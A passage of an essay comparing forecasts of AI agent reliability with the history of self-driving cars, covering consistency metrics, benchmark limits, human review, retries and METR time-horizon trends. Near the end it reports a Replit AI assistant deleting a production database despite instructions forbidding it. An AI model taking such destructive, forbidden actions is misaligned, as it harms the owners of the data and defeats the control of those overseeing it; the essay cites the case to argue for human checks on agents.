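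However, Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from the failure rate, so that higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise it. Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$, averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half scores a perfect 1. Their result is good evidence that agents remain unpredictable, but it doesn't show that each further nine of accuracy takes longer than the last.

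The tests are also too small to measure later nines. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate was below about 2 percent. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors that would have hidden any progress beyond the first nine. The researchers used one setup for each benchmark and acknowledge that other setups might give different results.

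### Catching errors before they do harm

The strongest reply to the self-driving analogy is that people can often check an agent's work before it has any effect. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. Narayanan similarly told Cotra that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than shopping agents, because writing a report doesn't spend anyone's money.

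Checking an AI agent's work can make the accepted work more reliable without improving the agent. Suppose an agent gets 90 percent of its tasks right, and a reviewer catches 99 percent of its errors and accepts all its correct work. Only 0.11 percent of the accepted work is then wrong, which is almost 99.9 percent reliability. If the reviewer catches only 90 percent of the errors, 1.1 percent of the accepted work is wrong. Reviewers may also pay less attention as agents improve, just as safety drivers may when cars improve.

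Retrying helps less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. If an agent succeeded half the time and its attempts were independent, it would fail ten times in a row on only about one in 1,000 tasks. But METR found that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would raise its success rate on these tasks only to about two thirds. With a good test, the user would still learn that the agent had failed, so the failure would cause a delay rather than an undetected error, as when a self-driving car stops safely and asks for help.

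Some work has no good tests. METR says agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than under automatic scoring, which suggests that automatic tests miss many faults. Cotra asked Narayanan whether a slow, expensive agent that triple-checked every step and could reliably plan a wedding would change his mind. He said it would be "super convincing", because the cost would soon fall, but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could produce that reliability.

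### Faster progress, on easier tests

Software agents have also improved much faster than Tesla's driver assistance, which by METR's estimate takes about five and a half years to add a nine. In the same comparison, METR found that time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. At a constant failure rate, that is equivalent to adding a nine every seven to 20 months. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent on tasks of a given length would take one to three and a half years at the software pace, but 11 years at Tesla's.

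The comparison is not entirely fair, because driving was the only field METR measured in real use. It measured the others with benchmarks, which are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar tasks. METR doesn't know whether agents' horizons on real work are shorter by a fixed factor or are also growing more slowly. If they are ten times shorter but still double every four months, agents reach a given horizon on real tasks about 13 months later than on benchmarks. If they also double more slowly, that delay keeps growing.

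Software has clear advantages over cars. Patel pointed out that a car's model must react quickly, which limits its size, and that another copy of an agent costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world. These advantages should speed up both improvement and adoption, though companies can deploy a faulty agent just as quickly.

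### Where self-driving is a good precedent

The history of self-driving is most relevant to forecasts about work in which errors are serious and hard to reverse, the AI system has no time to ask a person, and it faces an open-ended variety of situations.

| Work | Can someone undo an error? | Is there time to check? | How useful is the precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report for an expert to read | Yes | Yes | Weak |
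| Writing code that must pass tests and review | Usually, before release | Yes | Weak |
| Giving refunds without human approval | Often, at a cost | Only if the company adds a delay | Moderate |
| Changing a live database unsupervised | Only with good backups | Only if the agent stops to ask | Strong |
| Controlling a robot among people | Not after an injury | Often no | Strong |

The same agent can move from one row to another when its owner changes its permissions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant had only been able to propose the deletion, a person could have rejected it.

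A forecast for agents needs to specify the task, the acceptable failure rate and who checks the work. Agents that write code for review have already spread without reaching many nines of reliability. An agent that could replace an employee in any office job, with nobody checking its work, would need to be far more reliable. The history of self-driving gives good reason to doubt forecasts that such an agent will arrive soon if they are based on demonstrations or on the length of tasks that agents complete half the time.
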